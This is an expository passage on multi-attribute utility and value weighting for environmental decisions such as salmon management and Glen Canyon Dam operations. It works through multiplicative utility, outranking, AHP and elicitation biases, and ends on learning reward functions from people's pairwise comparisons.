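An analyst can use two coin tosses to test whether a person's utility is the sum of separate scores for fish and income. In the first toss, heads brings the best level of both, and tails brings the worst of both. In the second, heads brings the most fish with the lowest income, and tails brings the fewest fish with the highest income. Each attribute has an even chance of its best and worst level in both tosses, so a person whose scores add must be indifferent between the tosses.

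Bell asked Clark a question of this kind about the number of good recreation regions in the forest in two successive years. Clark preferred the gamble that avoided two very bad years together, so his scores could not simply be added. But his later comparisons of sure outcomes fitted the additive form. Bell went back to him and found that the preference came from one extreme outcome, two successive years with no good regions. When Bell replaced the zero with a positive number, Clark was indifferent between the gambles, and Bell used the sum. The condition for adding scores held over the ordinary range but failed at zero, so it may also fail in models of species that could disappear.

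### The multiplicative form

When additive independence fails, a weaker condition called *utility independence* may still hold. An attribute is utility independent of the others if a person's choices between gambles on it don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. To test this, an analyst could ask what guaranteed number of fish is as good as an even chance of 20,000 or 90,000, and check whether the answer changes with farm income. Keeney (1971) introduced the condition in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*.

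If each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, the utility function must have the form

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K k₁k₂ u₁u₂

The constant K controls an interaction between the two scores, and K = 0 gives the sum again. The weights no longer have to add up to 1. Since the best outcome must still score 1, setting u₁ = u₂ = 1 gives

K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) ÷ (k₁k₂)

With k₁ = k₂ = 0.4, K is 0.2 ÷ 0.16 = 1.25. An outcome halfway up both curves scores

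0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.45

An outcome with the best level of one attribute and the worst of the other scores 0.40. A sum with equal weights would give both outcomes 0.5.

A positive K makes the attributes *complements*, meaning that improving one is worth more when the other is at a better level. In this example, raising the first attribute from worst to best adds 0.4 when the second is at its worst and 0.6 when it is at its best. The same person prefers gambles in which good outcomes occur together. A coin toss between both attributes at their best and both at their worst has an expected utility of 0.5, while a toss that always pairs one attribute's best with the other's worst has an expected utility of 0.4.

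A negative K makes the objectives *substitutes*, so a good result on one partly makes up for a poor result on the other. If k₁ = k₂ = 0.6, then K is about −0.56. A coin toss that always gives the best result on one objective and the worst on the other has an expected utility of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a toss between the best on both and the worst on both. People with a negative K will accept a mixed result to avoid the risk of getting the worst on both.

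For three or more attributes, the formula becomes

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

and K is the nonzero solution, greater than −1, of the equation with every score set to 1. It applies if one attribute is utility independent of the rest and its trade-offs with each other attribute don't depend on the remaining ones. *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, Keeney's paper of 1974, points out that this makes only as many assumptions as there are attributes. Each involves either trade-offs between two attributes or gambles on one, so a person can judge whether it holds.

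On the Skeena, Hilborn's answers for the net fishermen gave weights of 0.8 for income (from nothing to $25,000 a year), 0.36 for days worked (from 100 down to none) and 0.17 for the number of salmon species (from 1 to 10). The weights add up to 1.33, which makes K about −0.73. Keeney checked the sign with a pair of gambles. As a negative K implies, Hilborn preferred a 50–50 gamble between earning $25,000 for 100 days' work and earning nothing for no work to one between earning $25,000 for no work and earning nothing for 100 days' work.

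People can find it hard to decide the sign of the interaction between two objectives. Bell reports that Clark wavered over whether logging jobs and forest recreation were substitutes or complements. The argument for substitutes was that people who lose their jobs should at least be able to enjoy the forest, and that in a boom they can overlook its poor state. The argument for complements was that the unemployed probably aren't the ones who spend weekends in the forest, and that the public would be angry to see high logging profits beside ruined scenery. Clark ended up indifferent, so Bell set the interaction to zero.

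When outcomes are certain, the multiplicative form ranks options in the same order as a sum with one term per objective. In the example with K = 1.25, log(1 + 0.5u₁) + log(1 + 0.5u₂) gives the same ranking. The analyst can therefore avoid the interaction by applying a nonlinear transformation to each objective's utility. This does not work for gambles, because the model averages scores across possible outcomes, and the logarithm changes the sizes of those scores.

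### How often addition fails

Swiss work on rivers suggests that experts often reject a plain weighted sum. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold* describes detailed interviews with five river ecologists and a hydraulic engineer. They gave nonlinear value functions for 81 per cent of the attributes and recommended multiplicative aggregation, a term that can cover other formulas besides Keeney's, in 76 per cent of cases. None of them was ever risk-neutral. They disagreed about the shape of the value function for shoreline length per length of river, with both linear and nonlinear answers. In *Identifying non-additive multi-attribute value functions based on uncertain indifference statements* (2019), researchers asked four experts for trade-offs at several points in the range, instead of one per pair of attributes, and again found that non-additive formulas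 were worth considering.

*Multi-criteria decision support for the management of freshwater ecosystems* gives the main reason not to use a weighted average. Such an average lets a good score on one ecological objective make up for a bad score on another, which is wrong when the two are complementary. For example, fish need both clean water and somewhere to spawn, so even perfectly clean water is of little use to them in a concrete channel.

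But that example concerns how fish live, so it belongs in the part of the model that predicts fish numbers. The Swiss experts were rating the ecological state of rivers from dozens of indicators, many of which are means to a healthy river. Their answers may reflect ecology more than how people value ends. When every attribute is an end, as the previous section recommends, the utility function should have fewer interactions to handle.

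Better attributes can remove other failures. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of diners who want red wine with beef and white with fish, and note that many authors blame such cases on badly structured attributes. Keeney's paper on preference models describes a similar problem in a study of sites for nuclear power stations. Losing 1,000 salmon is a disaster in a stream of 1,000 but not in a stream of 50,000, so the number killed was a poor attribute by itself. For streams with fewer than 100,000 fish, the analysts built a two-attribute utility function from the percentage killed and the size of the population.

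There is also a case for simple models. Healey (1984) proposed a linear utility model for fisheries and applied it to New England herring and Skeena salmon, arguing that its simplicity and intuitive appeal were advantages. Keeney accepts additive and multiplicative forms as approximations even where their conditions don't hold exactly. That seems reasonable if a check of the extremes shows nothing alarming. In the dam example, bending one curve changed the recommendation while K stayed at zero, so it may be best to check the curves first.

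Even a carefully built utility function may not match the intuitive judgments of the person it represents. *Differing Goals of Salmon Management on the Skeena River* describes a follow-up in which ten people from interest groups and management agencies used both utility analysis and intuition to assess proposals for increasing the salmon. The two methods gave different results. The formula may have left something out, or people may have lost track of some attributes when judging by intuition. The analyst has to ask them which explanation is correct.

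### Prices instead of weights

Economists often convert every outcome into money. If the curves are straight lines, the resident's weights imply prices. 1,000 fish add 0.005 to the score and $1 million of farm income adds 0.015, so 3,000 fish are worth $1 million, as are 15 days on the lake. At these prices, A is worth $39.3 million a year, B $32.0 million and C $31.3 million, so their ranking is unchanged.

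Pricing is thus a restrictive special case of the additive form. Smith and Dyer show that the usual method assumes people would pay the same for an improvement however much money they had, which makes the value curve for money a straight line. Issues in Science and Technology's *Valuing the Environment for Decisionmaking* identifies another assumption, that the amount a person is willing to pay for something accurately measures how much better off it makes them. When planners add up these amounts, people with more money have more influence on the total.

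The best argument for using money as the common unit is that budgets and compensation are already in dollars. Money also lets us compare a dam with a hospital, and markets reveal some prices without our having to survey people. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic agree that society needs monetary assessments of environmental damage, but they object to asking people for one overall sum because it demands unrealistically difficult thinking from respondents.

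Totals can also leave out what is hard to price. IBM's *Valuation of the Wild Salmon Economy of the Skeena River Watershed* arrived at about $110 million, on a 2004 base, by counting only direct revenues to the region. Keeney's utility function scored the variety of salmon species as part of the fishermen's well-being, but a total like IBM's counts that variety only through any revenue it brings in.

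### Outranking

*Outranking methods* compare options in pairs and don't require a complete set of exchange rates. PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, is one of the best known. For each attribute, the user sets one difference that is too small to matter and a larger one that counts in full. Differences in between get partial credit. To measure how strongly one option beats another, the method adds up the weights of the attributes on which the first does better, each scaled by its credit. An option's *positive flow* is the average strength with which it beats the others, and its *negative flow* is the average strength with which they beat it.

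Suppose the resident ignores differences of up to 10 thousand fish, $2 million or 20 days, and counts differences of at least 30 thousand fish, $6 million or 60 days in full. A beats B on fish with a strength of 0.5, and B beats A on income with a strength of 0.3. The other pairs give the same two figures. Subtracting negative flow from positive flow gives 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. A's lead of 70 thousand fish over C counts no more than its lead of 40 thousand over B, so the weights behave more like votes than like rates of exchange.

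Outranking methods suit people who can say which differences matter but not how much of one thing they would give up for another. The thresholds stop small errors in the data from deciding the result, and a very large gain on one attribute can't make up for unlimited losses elsewhere. One version, PROMETHEE I, ranks an option above another only if neither the positive nor the negative flow contradicts that ranking, and otherwise leaves the two incomparable. A utility function always produces a ranking, even for people who refuse to make the trade. A section below covers this problem.

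The drawback is that an option's score depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose we add two poor policies to the dam example, each with 10 thousand fish and 80 days of access, one yielding $3 million and the other $2 million. A and B both dominate the new policies, so nobody would choose either of the additions. But B clearly beats them on fish and income, while A clearly beats them only on fish, so the net scores become 0.40 for B and 0.35 for A, and the recommendation switches to B. A planner comparing five reservoir sites can check for this effect, but a decision model searches through thousands of policies, most of them bad, so it needs a score for each outcome that doesn't depend on the other policies in the search.

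## Asking people for value curves and weights

In practice an analyst has to work out a resident's value curves and weights by asking questions, although the previous section assumed that the resident could supply them directly. The same person often gives different weights when the questions take a different form.

### Drawing a value curve

The quickest method is *direct rating*. The analyst scores the worst level 0 and the best 100, and the resident rates a few levels in between. The method suits constructed scales, such as the five described levels of community life at the lake.

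For fish or dollars, *bisection* is often easier, because the resident names a level instead of a score. The analyst asks which number of fish makes the increase from zero to that number worth as much as the increase from there to 100 thousand. The resident who drew the bent curve would say 35 thousand, so that level scores 0.5. Splitting each half the same way gives 26 thousand a score of 0.25 and 44 thousand a score of 0.75.

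These three answers are not enough to choose a policy. If the analyst joins the points with straight lines, A and B tie at 0.62, whereas the resident's full curve gave B 0.68 and A 0.63. The three answers don't show how sharply the curve flattens near 50 thousand fish. When the analyst asks a fourth question to split the top quarter, the resident answers 49 thousand, which puts B ahead again, by 0.67 to 0.63. It is therefore worth asking extra questions about the levels that the leading policies would produce.

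Both methods give curves for guaranteed outcomes. To rank gambles, the analyst asks what guaranteed number of fish is as good as an even chance of none or 100 thousand, and gives that number a score of 0.5. A cautious resident will name fewer than 35 thousand.

### Finding the weights

In *swing weighting*, the analyst describes the worst case on every attribute: no fish, no farm income and no days on the lake. The resident then picks one attribute to raise to the top of its range and chooses fish, which gets 100 points. The resident would raise farm income next and then lake access, and rates those improvements at 60 and 40 points compared with fish. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These points imply that the improvements in income and access are together worth exactly as much as the one in fish. The analyst should read that back to the resident,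 who may want to change the points.

A *trade-off question* compares two outcomes that differ on only two attributes. One outcome has 100 thousand fish and no farm income. The other has $20 million of farm income, and the analyst varies its number of fish until the resident finds the two equally good. With the bent curve, this happens at about 31 thousand fish, which scores 0.4. The resident has given up 0.6 of the fish score for the full range of income, so the weight on income is 0.6 times the weight on fish. A similar question about the lake gives an answer of about 39 thousand fish and a ratio of 0.4, which leads to the same three weights. These ratios depend on the value curve, and an analyst who assumed a straight line would calculate 0.69 instead of 0.6 from the answer of 31 thousand.

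The *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, calculates weights from pairwise ratios. For each pair of attributes, the resident says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more). Suppose the resident answers 2 for fish over income, 2 for income over access and 3 for fish over access. With three attributes, the analyst can multiply each one's ratios, take the cube root and rescale the results to add up to 1. The weights are then about 0.54 for fish, 0.30 for income and 0.16 for access.

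The answers don't quite fit together, because 2 × 2 is 4 and the resident said 3. Saaty's check measures the mismatch by λ, the largest eigenvalue of the table of ratios, which equals the number of attributes, n, when the answers fit perfectly:

consistency ratio = (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1) ÷ (the average of the same quantity for random answers)

Here λ is 3.009 and the average for random answers is 0.58, so the ratio is 0.008, far below the usual limit of 0.1. If the resident had said that access was twice as important as fish, the ratio would be 0.43 and the analyst would ask again. But the check can't detect a person who ignores the ranges, because their answers about "importance" in general can still be perfectly consistent.

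AHP has a more serious problem when analysts also use it to score the options. In its original form, the scores on each attribute add up to 1 across the options, so every new option changes the others' scores. For example, a second resident weights the three attributes equally, and each policy's score on an attribute is its share of the total fish, income or access. Overall, C gets 0.36, A 0.33 and B 0.31. If C is listed twice under different names, A gets 0.27, each copy of C gets 0.25, and B gets 0.23, so the recommendation moves from C to A. This change in order is called *rank reversal*. Listing the same release schedule twice doesn't change its effects on the river, though some defenders of AHP argue that an option can be worth less when it has copies. Dividing by the best score instead of the total prevents the reversal in this example, but not in every case. A decision model can avoid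 the problem by taking only the weights from AHP and scoring outcomes with value curves over fixed ranges.

Respondents in a *discrete choice survey* see two or three outcomes side by side, such as policies A and B, and pick one instead of stating weights. With straight value curves, a single choice of A over B shows only that the weight on fish is more than three-quarters of the weight on income. Researchers therefore give many people a series of choices and estimate the weights statistically, using the methods in the next section.

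| Method | Judgments for 3 attributes | Judgments for 18 attributes | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | A ranking and 2 scores | A ranking and 17 scores | A workshop with many attributes |
| Trade-off questions | 2 exact indifferences | 17 exact indifferences | A few attributes, high stakes and an analyst present |
| AHP | 3 ratios | 153 ratios | A few attributes and people who would rather compare in words |
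| Choice survey | Several choices each | Too much to read on one card | A large public that will not attend workshops |

### The Glen Canyon Dam analysis

In 2011 the US Department of the Interior began work on a 20-year operating plan for Glen Canyon Dam, which is on the Colorado River in Arizona, upstream of the Grand Canyon. *Decision Analysis to Support Development of the Glen Canyon Dam* (Runge, LaGory and colleagues, 2015) reports how the government asked interested parties for weights.

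The Bureau of Reclamation and the National Park Service, which led the work, set 12 resource goals. They worked with teams of experts to identify 18 performance metrics covering eight of these goals. Some were direct measures, such as the lowest number of adult humpback chub, an endangered fish, over the 20 years (from 3,000 to 8,500) and the value of the electricity generated (from $120 million to $200 million a year). Others were proxies, such as the share of sand carried at high flows, used to represent sandbar building. The analysts left two goals out of the calculation: restoring natural processes, which was too multifaceted for a single metric, and water deliveries, which did not differ between the plans.

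They compared seven alternatives, four of which had several versions, for a total of 19 long-term strategies. Alternative A continued existing operations. An association of power distributors proposed B, which let releases follow the demand for electricity more closely. F imitated the river's natural seasonal flow, and G kept the flow steady all year. Many strategies included short artificial floods to rebuild sandbars, and some included killing trout, which eat young chub. Ten modelling teams predicted how each strategy would do on each metric.

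In April 2014 the agencies held a two-day workshop on the metrics and gave participants several weeks to fill in a swing-weighting form. The form divided the metrics into eight groups because few people can compare 18 improvements at once. Participants ranked and scored the metrics within each group. They then ranked and scored the groups, imagining that every metric in a group improved from its worst level to its best at the same time.

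In its letter, the Salt River Project, a public power utility, gave 100 points to hydropower, 75 to humpback chub, 60 to archaeological sites, 40 to the trout fishery, and 20 each to recreation and riverside vegetation. It gave none to sediment or tribal resources. The points total 315, so hydropower's weight is 100/315, or about 0.32, which the utility split equally between energy and generating capacity.

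Fourteen of the 27 invited organisations took part: three federal agencies, two Arizona state agencies, three tribes, three power organisations, and groups representing fly fishers, river guides and park conservation. The two lead agencies averaged their weights, which left 13 sets. The biggest difference was that the power organisations put more weight on hydropower, while others put more on sediment, vegetation, steady flows and avoiding the removal of trout. Five of the sets give the following scores, which are comparable only within a column.

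| Strategy | Lead agencies | Hualapai Tribe | River guides | Utah power systems | Power distributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: existing operations | 0.479 | 0.530 | 0.429 | 0.448 | 0.459 |
| B2: more hydropower | 0.454 | 0.477 | 0.384 | **0.495** | **0.484** |
| D4: compromise | **0.628** | **0.646** | 0.662 | 0.460 | 0.445 |
| F: natural seasons | 0.559 | 0.536 | 0.622 | 0.269 | 0.293 |
| G: steady flow | 0.605 | 0.588 | **0.669** | 0.385 | 0.397 |

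D4 ranked first under ten of the 13 sets of weights, including those of all three tribes. B2 ranked first under the weights of two power organisations, and G under those of the river guides. F ranked last of the 19 strategies under the three power organisations' weights, but far above existing operations under the river guides' weights. Uncertainty about the river's future flow makes the ranking less decisive. Under the lead agencies' weights, nine other strategies were effectively tied with D4.

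The lead agencies designed alternative D after seeing preliminary results, by combining features of C and E. They didn't have to ask for weights again because swing weights depend on the ranges of the metrics, not on the list of options.

The analysts also tested whether settling several long-running scientific disputes, such as how much trout harm young chub, would change the choice of strategy. They tried 16 combinations of hypotheses. For 11 of the 13 sets of weights, the same strategy was best under every combination. For the other two, the expected gain from knowing which hypotheses were true was below 0.1 per cent. Among the strategies listed, the choice depended much more on values than on the disputed biology. Runge and colleagues note that the biology might have mattered more if the list had included a device for warming the water released from the dam.

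Tribal representatives described many goals, including respect for all life, the sacred integrity of the canyons, the tribes' duty of stewardship and the health of the whole river, which many tribes regard as a sentient being. The calculation included only three tribal metrics: the amount of marsh vegetation, the number of years in which crews removed trout, and the number of years in which managers used flows designed to kill young trout. The analysts judged that sacred integrity and stewardship would not differ measurably between the strategies, so they discussed them only in the text of the environmental statement. That is a valid reason to leave them out of a ranking, but it means the tribes' scores for D4 do not show whether D4 met their deepest concerns. The Hopi and Zuni had objected most strongly to the killing of trout, and the Zuni did not submit weights.

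Three other tribes, the agency that markets the dam's power, and all six other states in the river basin also declined. Those who declined doubted that numbers could capture every resource, distrusted the method, preferred to comment in a familiar format, or did not want to be forced into explicit value judgments. Many feared that the calculation would determine the decision, despite repeated assurances that it was one input among several.

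Some participants added disclaimers to their weights. Arizona's Department of Water Resources wrote that its weights did not reflect the state's broader policies and that alternative E, which the basin states had written, showed its priorities better, although its weights ranked D4 above every version of E. The Salt River Project said it gave tribal resources zero because the metrics did not represent tribal interests well, and sediment zero because sediment was only a means to other ends. The power distributors said that organisers had advised anyone who objected to a metric to give it a very low weight or zero. A zero could therefore mean that a participant did not care about a resource or that it thought the metric was poor, and the calculation treated both the same way. It would have been better to record objections to a metric separately and ask what weight a sound metric would deserve.

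In December 2016 the Department of the Interior adopted alternative D.

### Ignoring the range

As the previous section showed, widening the range for fish to 0–200 thousand without changing the weights switches the recommendation from A to C. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns that this can happen with any weighted average, including AHP.

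People do adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Gregory Fischer varied the ranges in two experiments and compared three ways of asking for weights. Researchers measure the adjustment with an index that is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust their weights fully. Monat (2009) reports in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* that Fischer's subjects scored 0.12 when they rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-off questions. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber also found too little adjustment with both methods they tested, with an average index of 0.34.

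In the dam example, adjusting fully would mean raising the points for fish from 100 to 200. A returns to first place once the resident raises them above about 131, just under a third of the way. Someone who adjusts as little as the average subject in von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments would only just reach the right answer.

Monat shows that even the better methods can fail. A buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 is choosing between a Cavalier at $15,900, a Saturn at $16,000 and an Accord at $16,100. The Accord is the best on fuel economy, performance and style. If the price scale runs only from $15,900 to $16,100 and the buyer doesn't adjust the weights, the Cavalier wins easily because it is $200 cheaper than the Accord. If the buyer adjusts the weights as much as Fischer's swing-weighting subjects did (an index of 0.62), the Cavalier still wins, by 5.1 points to 4.9. With full adjustment,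 the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

Monat proposes replacing these local scales with global ones, which run from the worst to the best value the buyer can imagine, and returning to plain importance ratings. Wide, fixed ranges are good for a decision model, which will search many outcomes that nobody considered during the interview. The importance ratings are harder to defend, because they leave each person to imagine a range. Monat worries that swing weights on a global scale would adjust for the range twice, but they would not if the swing question covered the same range as the scale.

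People also have to be thinking of the ranges on the form when they assign points. When the Salt River Project explained its low score for rafting, it compared a change of 600 passengers a year with 1,000 more chub or $9 million more in hydropower. The ranges on the form were 1,300 passengers, 5,500 chub and $80 million. If the utility based its points on the smaller differences, the calculation gave hydropower too little weight relative to rafting. An analyst can catch this error by asking people to describe the improvement they just scored, or by checking the weights with one trade-off question.

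### Splitting an objective to gain weight

Suppose the form for the dam splits farm income into two lines, crops and livestock, and the resident gives each of them 60 points. The total rises to 260, and farm income's share rises from 0.3 to 0.46. If both lines have the same scores as the original single line, C beats A by 0.57 to 0.50. Farmers who wanted this result could get it just by arguing for more detail on the form.

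Hämäläinen and Alaja tested this *splitting bias* on a real dispute over regulating a lake and river system in Finland in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (2008). University students and local residents weighted the same concerns, divided into more or fewer parts, after instruction meant to prevent the bias. Most of the students avoided it, but nearly all of the residents showed it, and the total weight of a concern grew in proportion to the number of parts it was divided into. This is worrying for public consultation, where most participants are more like the residents.

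Some of the earlier evidence is weaker because many experiments compared averages over large groups. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) points out that these averages tend towards equal weights and do not describe any individual. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports that splitting an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it. An analyst therefore can't correct for splitting with one standard formula.

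Weighting in groups, as at Glen Canyon, reduces the problem but makes a metric's weight depend on how many others share its group. Vegetation and sediment each had one metric there, while recreation had three. Someone who scored all eight groups equally, and the metrics within each group equally, would give the vegetation metric 0.125 and each recreation metric 0.042. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) examined 61 environmental and energy cases and found signs of this effect in real decisions.

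The best protection is to settle the list before anyone gives weights, with about the same detail for each concern. Some analysts also hide the details until people have weighted the main objectives. This stops the number of lines under an objective from affecting its weight, but people may then not know what a broad label such as "environment" covers.

### Starting from equal weights

People who have to divide 100 points may start with equal shares and adjust them too little, a form of *anchoring*. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs use this idea to estimate and correct the error. If the resident moved only 70 per cent of the way from equal weights towards 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the stated weights would be 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24. An analyst who knew the figure of 70 per cent could work backwards to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.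 Finding that figure is difficult because it requires the same person to weight the attributes in more than one grouping.

The evidence that people tend to equalise weights is mixed. Much of it comes from experiments in which people divided money or probabilities. Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of the tendency in their 61 cases, and they cite an experiment by Weber and others in which the gap between the largest and smallest weights grew with the number of objectives. The range and splitting errors are better supported and deserve more of an analyst's time.

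The numbers a method offers can also anchor people's answers. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997), people chose their own decision problem and weighted its attributes with five methods. The weights differed, largely because the methods led people to limit their answers to different sets of numbers. AHP explicitly limits answers to a scale that stops at 9, so no attribute can get a weight above 0.75 among four or 0.5 among ten, even if the respondent cares about almost nothing else.

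### Are the preferences there to find?

Different methods can produce different weights, which raises the question of whether people have weights before an analyst asks. In experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. Fischer found a similar pattern with weights, in that trade-off questions gave more weight to the most important attribute than swing weighting or direct ratings did. If people already had complete preferences, the form of the question should not matter. Many psychologists conclude that people construct preferences while answering, at least for unfamiliar choices such as fish against farm income.

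An opponent of elicitation could object that the weights then reflect the questionnaire rather than the resident's values. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, who objected to asking people for a single dollar sum, accept that people construct their values, but they compare the analyst to an architect who helps people build a defensible statement of those values, rather than an archaeologist who uncovers one. This went well with Bell's ecologists, who arrived at an aim for the forest that none of them had stated before. People also construct preferences when they vote on a dam or argue about it at a meeting, usually with less information about the consequences.

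The reply holds only if the procedure can show people their mistakes. An analyst can ask for the weights by two methods, show the resident where the results differ, and let the resident decide which answer to change. The resident should also see which policy the weights favour and be free to revise them, although someone who knows the result can adjust the weights to get the policy they already preferred. It helps to ask for the weights before showing the result, and to record every later change and the reason for it.

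Construction also affects some conclusions much more than others. The resident will prefer more fish to fewer however the analyst asks, but the exact rate of exchange depends on the question. The choice may not need an exact rate. With the bent curve and the weights on income and access kept at a ratio of three to two, B scores highest for any weight on fish between 0.26 and 0.69. If swing weighting gives 0.5 and trade-off questions give 0.6, the resident can leave the difference unresolved. If the two answers fall on either side of 0.69, the analyst should report that the choice between A and B is still open.

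## Learning rewards from comparisons, past decisions and written goals

Swing weighting and trade-off questions require people to give numbers. Many people find it easier to pick one of two outcomes, as in a choice survey. Others have already shown what they want through years of decisions, or have written it down in a plan. Machine-learning researchers have developed methods for turning these choices, past decisions and written plans into rewards. These methods require less from people than an interview does, but they rely on more assumptions about how people choose.

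### From choices to weights

A resident who picks policy A over B today might choose differently on another day. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, treats each choice as partly random. The probability of choosing A over B rises with the difference in their utilities, d = u(A) − u(B):

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

The probability is 50 per cent when the utilities are equal and approaches 100 per cent as A's lead grows. The weights no longer have to add up to 1, because their overall size now represents how consistently the person answers. With straight value curves and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A leads B by 0.11, and the model predicts that the resident will choose A 53 per cent of the time. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, the lead is 1.1 and the prediction is 75 per cent.

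To estimate the weights, a program looks for the ones that make the recorded answers most probable. The *likelihood* of a set of weights w is the product of the probabilities it gives to all the answers:

L(w) = P(answer 1) × P(answer 2) × P(answer 3) × …

Programs usually climb towards the maximum in small steps, using the slope of the logarithm of L. After one answer, the program adds this to the weights:

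step size × (1 − P) × (scores of the chosen outcome − scores of the rejected outcome)

Here P is the probability of the resident's answer under the old weights. Suppose the program starts with a weight of 3 on each attribute and a step size of 1. A beats B by 0.4 on fish, loses by 0.3 on farm income and ties on lake access, so its weighted lead is 0.3. If the resident picks A, P is 0.57. The weight on fish then rises to 3.17, the weight on income falls to 2.87, and the probability of picking A rises to 0.60. The weight on lake access stays at 3 because A and B give the same access. A less probable answer moves the weights further. If the resident had picked B, the weight on fish would have fallen to 2.77 and the weight on income would have risen to 3.17.

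The same formula works when the person compares two whole runs of the system, with u as the sum of the rewards in each run. A neural network can replace the weighted sum when nobody knows which attributes matter.

The assumption about randomness can be wrong. At weights of 5, 3 and 2, the formula predicts that the resident will choose the rejected policy D over B 40 per cent of the time, because the two policies' scores are close. Hardly anyone would, since B is at least as good on every objective. People make mistakes when outcomes are hard to compare, and outcomes that are close in value can still be easy to compare.

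The randomness can also hide a badly chosen formula. The resident who drew the bent curve prefers B to A and A to C. With straight curves, the first answer requires more weight on income than on fish, and the second requires the opposite. A program that fits straight curves and positive weights will shrink the weights, as if the resident were answering partly at random, instead of reporting the contradiction. Asking each question twice would show that the resident gives the same answers both times and that the formula is wrong.

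*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) also uses a version without randomness, in which each answer becomes a linear constraint, as in Bell's work on Clark's rankings. No positive weights then satisfy both of the resident's answers, so the analyst at least learns that something is wrong. Both versions let a person call two outcomes equally good but not answer "I can't compare them", which the next section treats as a different answer.

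### Choosing the next question

A yes-or-no answer carries much less information than an exact indifference, so the choice of questions matters. In *active learning*, the program uses the answers so far to pick the next question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use one rule for partly random answers and another for exact ones. When answers are partly random, their program keeps several reward models that fit the data and asks about the pair on which their predictions vary most. When answers are exact, it considers every set of weights that fits the answers so far. Among the pairs that these weights don't all rank the same way, it picks the one with the widest range of possible differences in score.

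Suppose the weights are positive and add up to 1, and the resident has already chosen A over B (so the weight on fish is more than three-quarters of the weight on income). Asking about A and D would reveal nothing, because A beats D under all the remaining weights. A's lead over C could be anything from −0.1 to 0.7, and B's lead over C anything from −0.1 to 0.3, so the rule picks A and C. A rule designed to eliminate as many weights as possible would instead pick B and C, because the remaining weights split 56 to 44 on that pair, whereas A already beats C under 77 per cent of them. Choosing the pair with the wider range is sensible if the aim is to avoid a serious mistake, but choosing the more even split is better for learning the weights themselves.

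Most methods take the pairs to be compared from real or simulated runs. EARS, a method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, instead makes up outcomes by drawing a total for each attribute at random from a plausible range. It needs no simulator, and the outcomes in each pair differ on only two attributes to make the comparison easier. The researchers tested it on pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway driving, and it matched or beat methods that compared real runs. They judged each learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 test runs matched the true reward's ranking.

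The answers in those tests came from a program applying a known reward or a language model reading a written specification, not from people. A resident may find it harder to judge an invented outcome, especially an impossible one such as record harvests in a year with no water. Swing weighting has the same difficulty because it starts from an imaginary worst case.

### Overall judgements, separate judgements and stated weights

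When there are several objectives, researchers can ask people to compare outcomes in three ways. They can ask which outcome is better overall, which is close to the decision people actually face but doesn't show how they weighted the objectives. They can ask about each objective separately, for example by having a biologist compare the fish and a farmer compare the harvests. The answers show what counts as good for fish, but not how much income people would give up for more fish. Researchers can also state the weights and ask which outcome is better if, say, fish get 60 per cent of the weight.

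Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine overall and separate judgements. Their program shows each person two runs and asks which is better overall and which is better on each value. It learns one reward per value, which everyone shares, and a set of weights for each group of like-minded people. (A later section covers pooling answers from different people.)

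The respondents were 15 simulated firefighters, who balanced following good practice against saving lives at any cost, and 28 simulated drivers, who balanced reaching their destination against safety and comfort. On new pairs, the learned rewards reproduced 96.8 per cent of the firefighters' overall preferences and 90.8 per cent of the drivers'. PbMORL, an earlier algorithm that learns from comparisons under many different weights, reproduced 92.2 and 89.0 per cent. The gap was larger on some individual values, such as the drivers' judgements of safety, where the figures were 88.3 per cent for the learned rewards and 75.0 per cent for PbMORL.

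A simpler version of the program learned only from a fixed set of comparisons. It predicted 91.5 per cent of the firefighters' preferences, almost as many as PbMORL, but the policies trained on its rewards had a *hypervolume* of 0. This measure is larger when a set of policies achieves better and more varied results. The full program scored 39.0, and policies trained on the true rewards scored 40.5. The fixed comparisons had not covered the behaviour that training led to, just as Clark's list had not covered high profit with full employment. The full program kept collecting people's comparisons of runs from its latest policies, so they could correct the reward for the behaviour that training produced.

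*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) uses stated weights and learns a separate reward model for each "teacher". If a teacher always judges by the same weights, the method can learn only the weighted total from the answers, not its parts. It therefore has the teacher make each judgement under slightly different weights, centred on the teacher's own.

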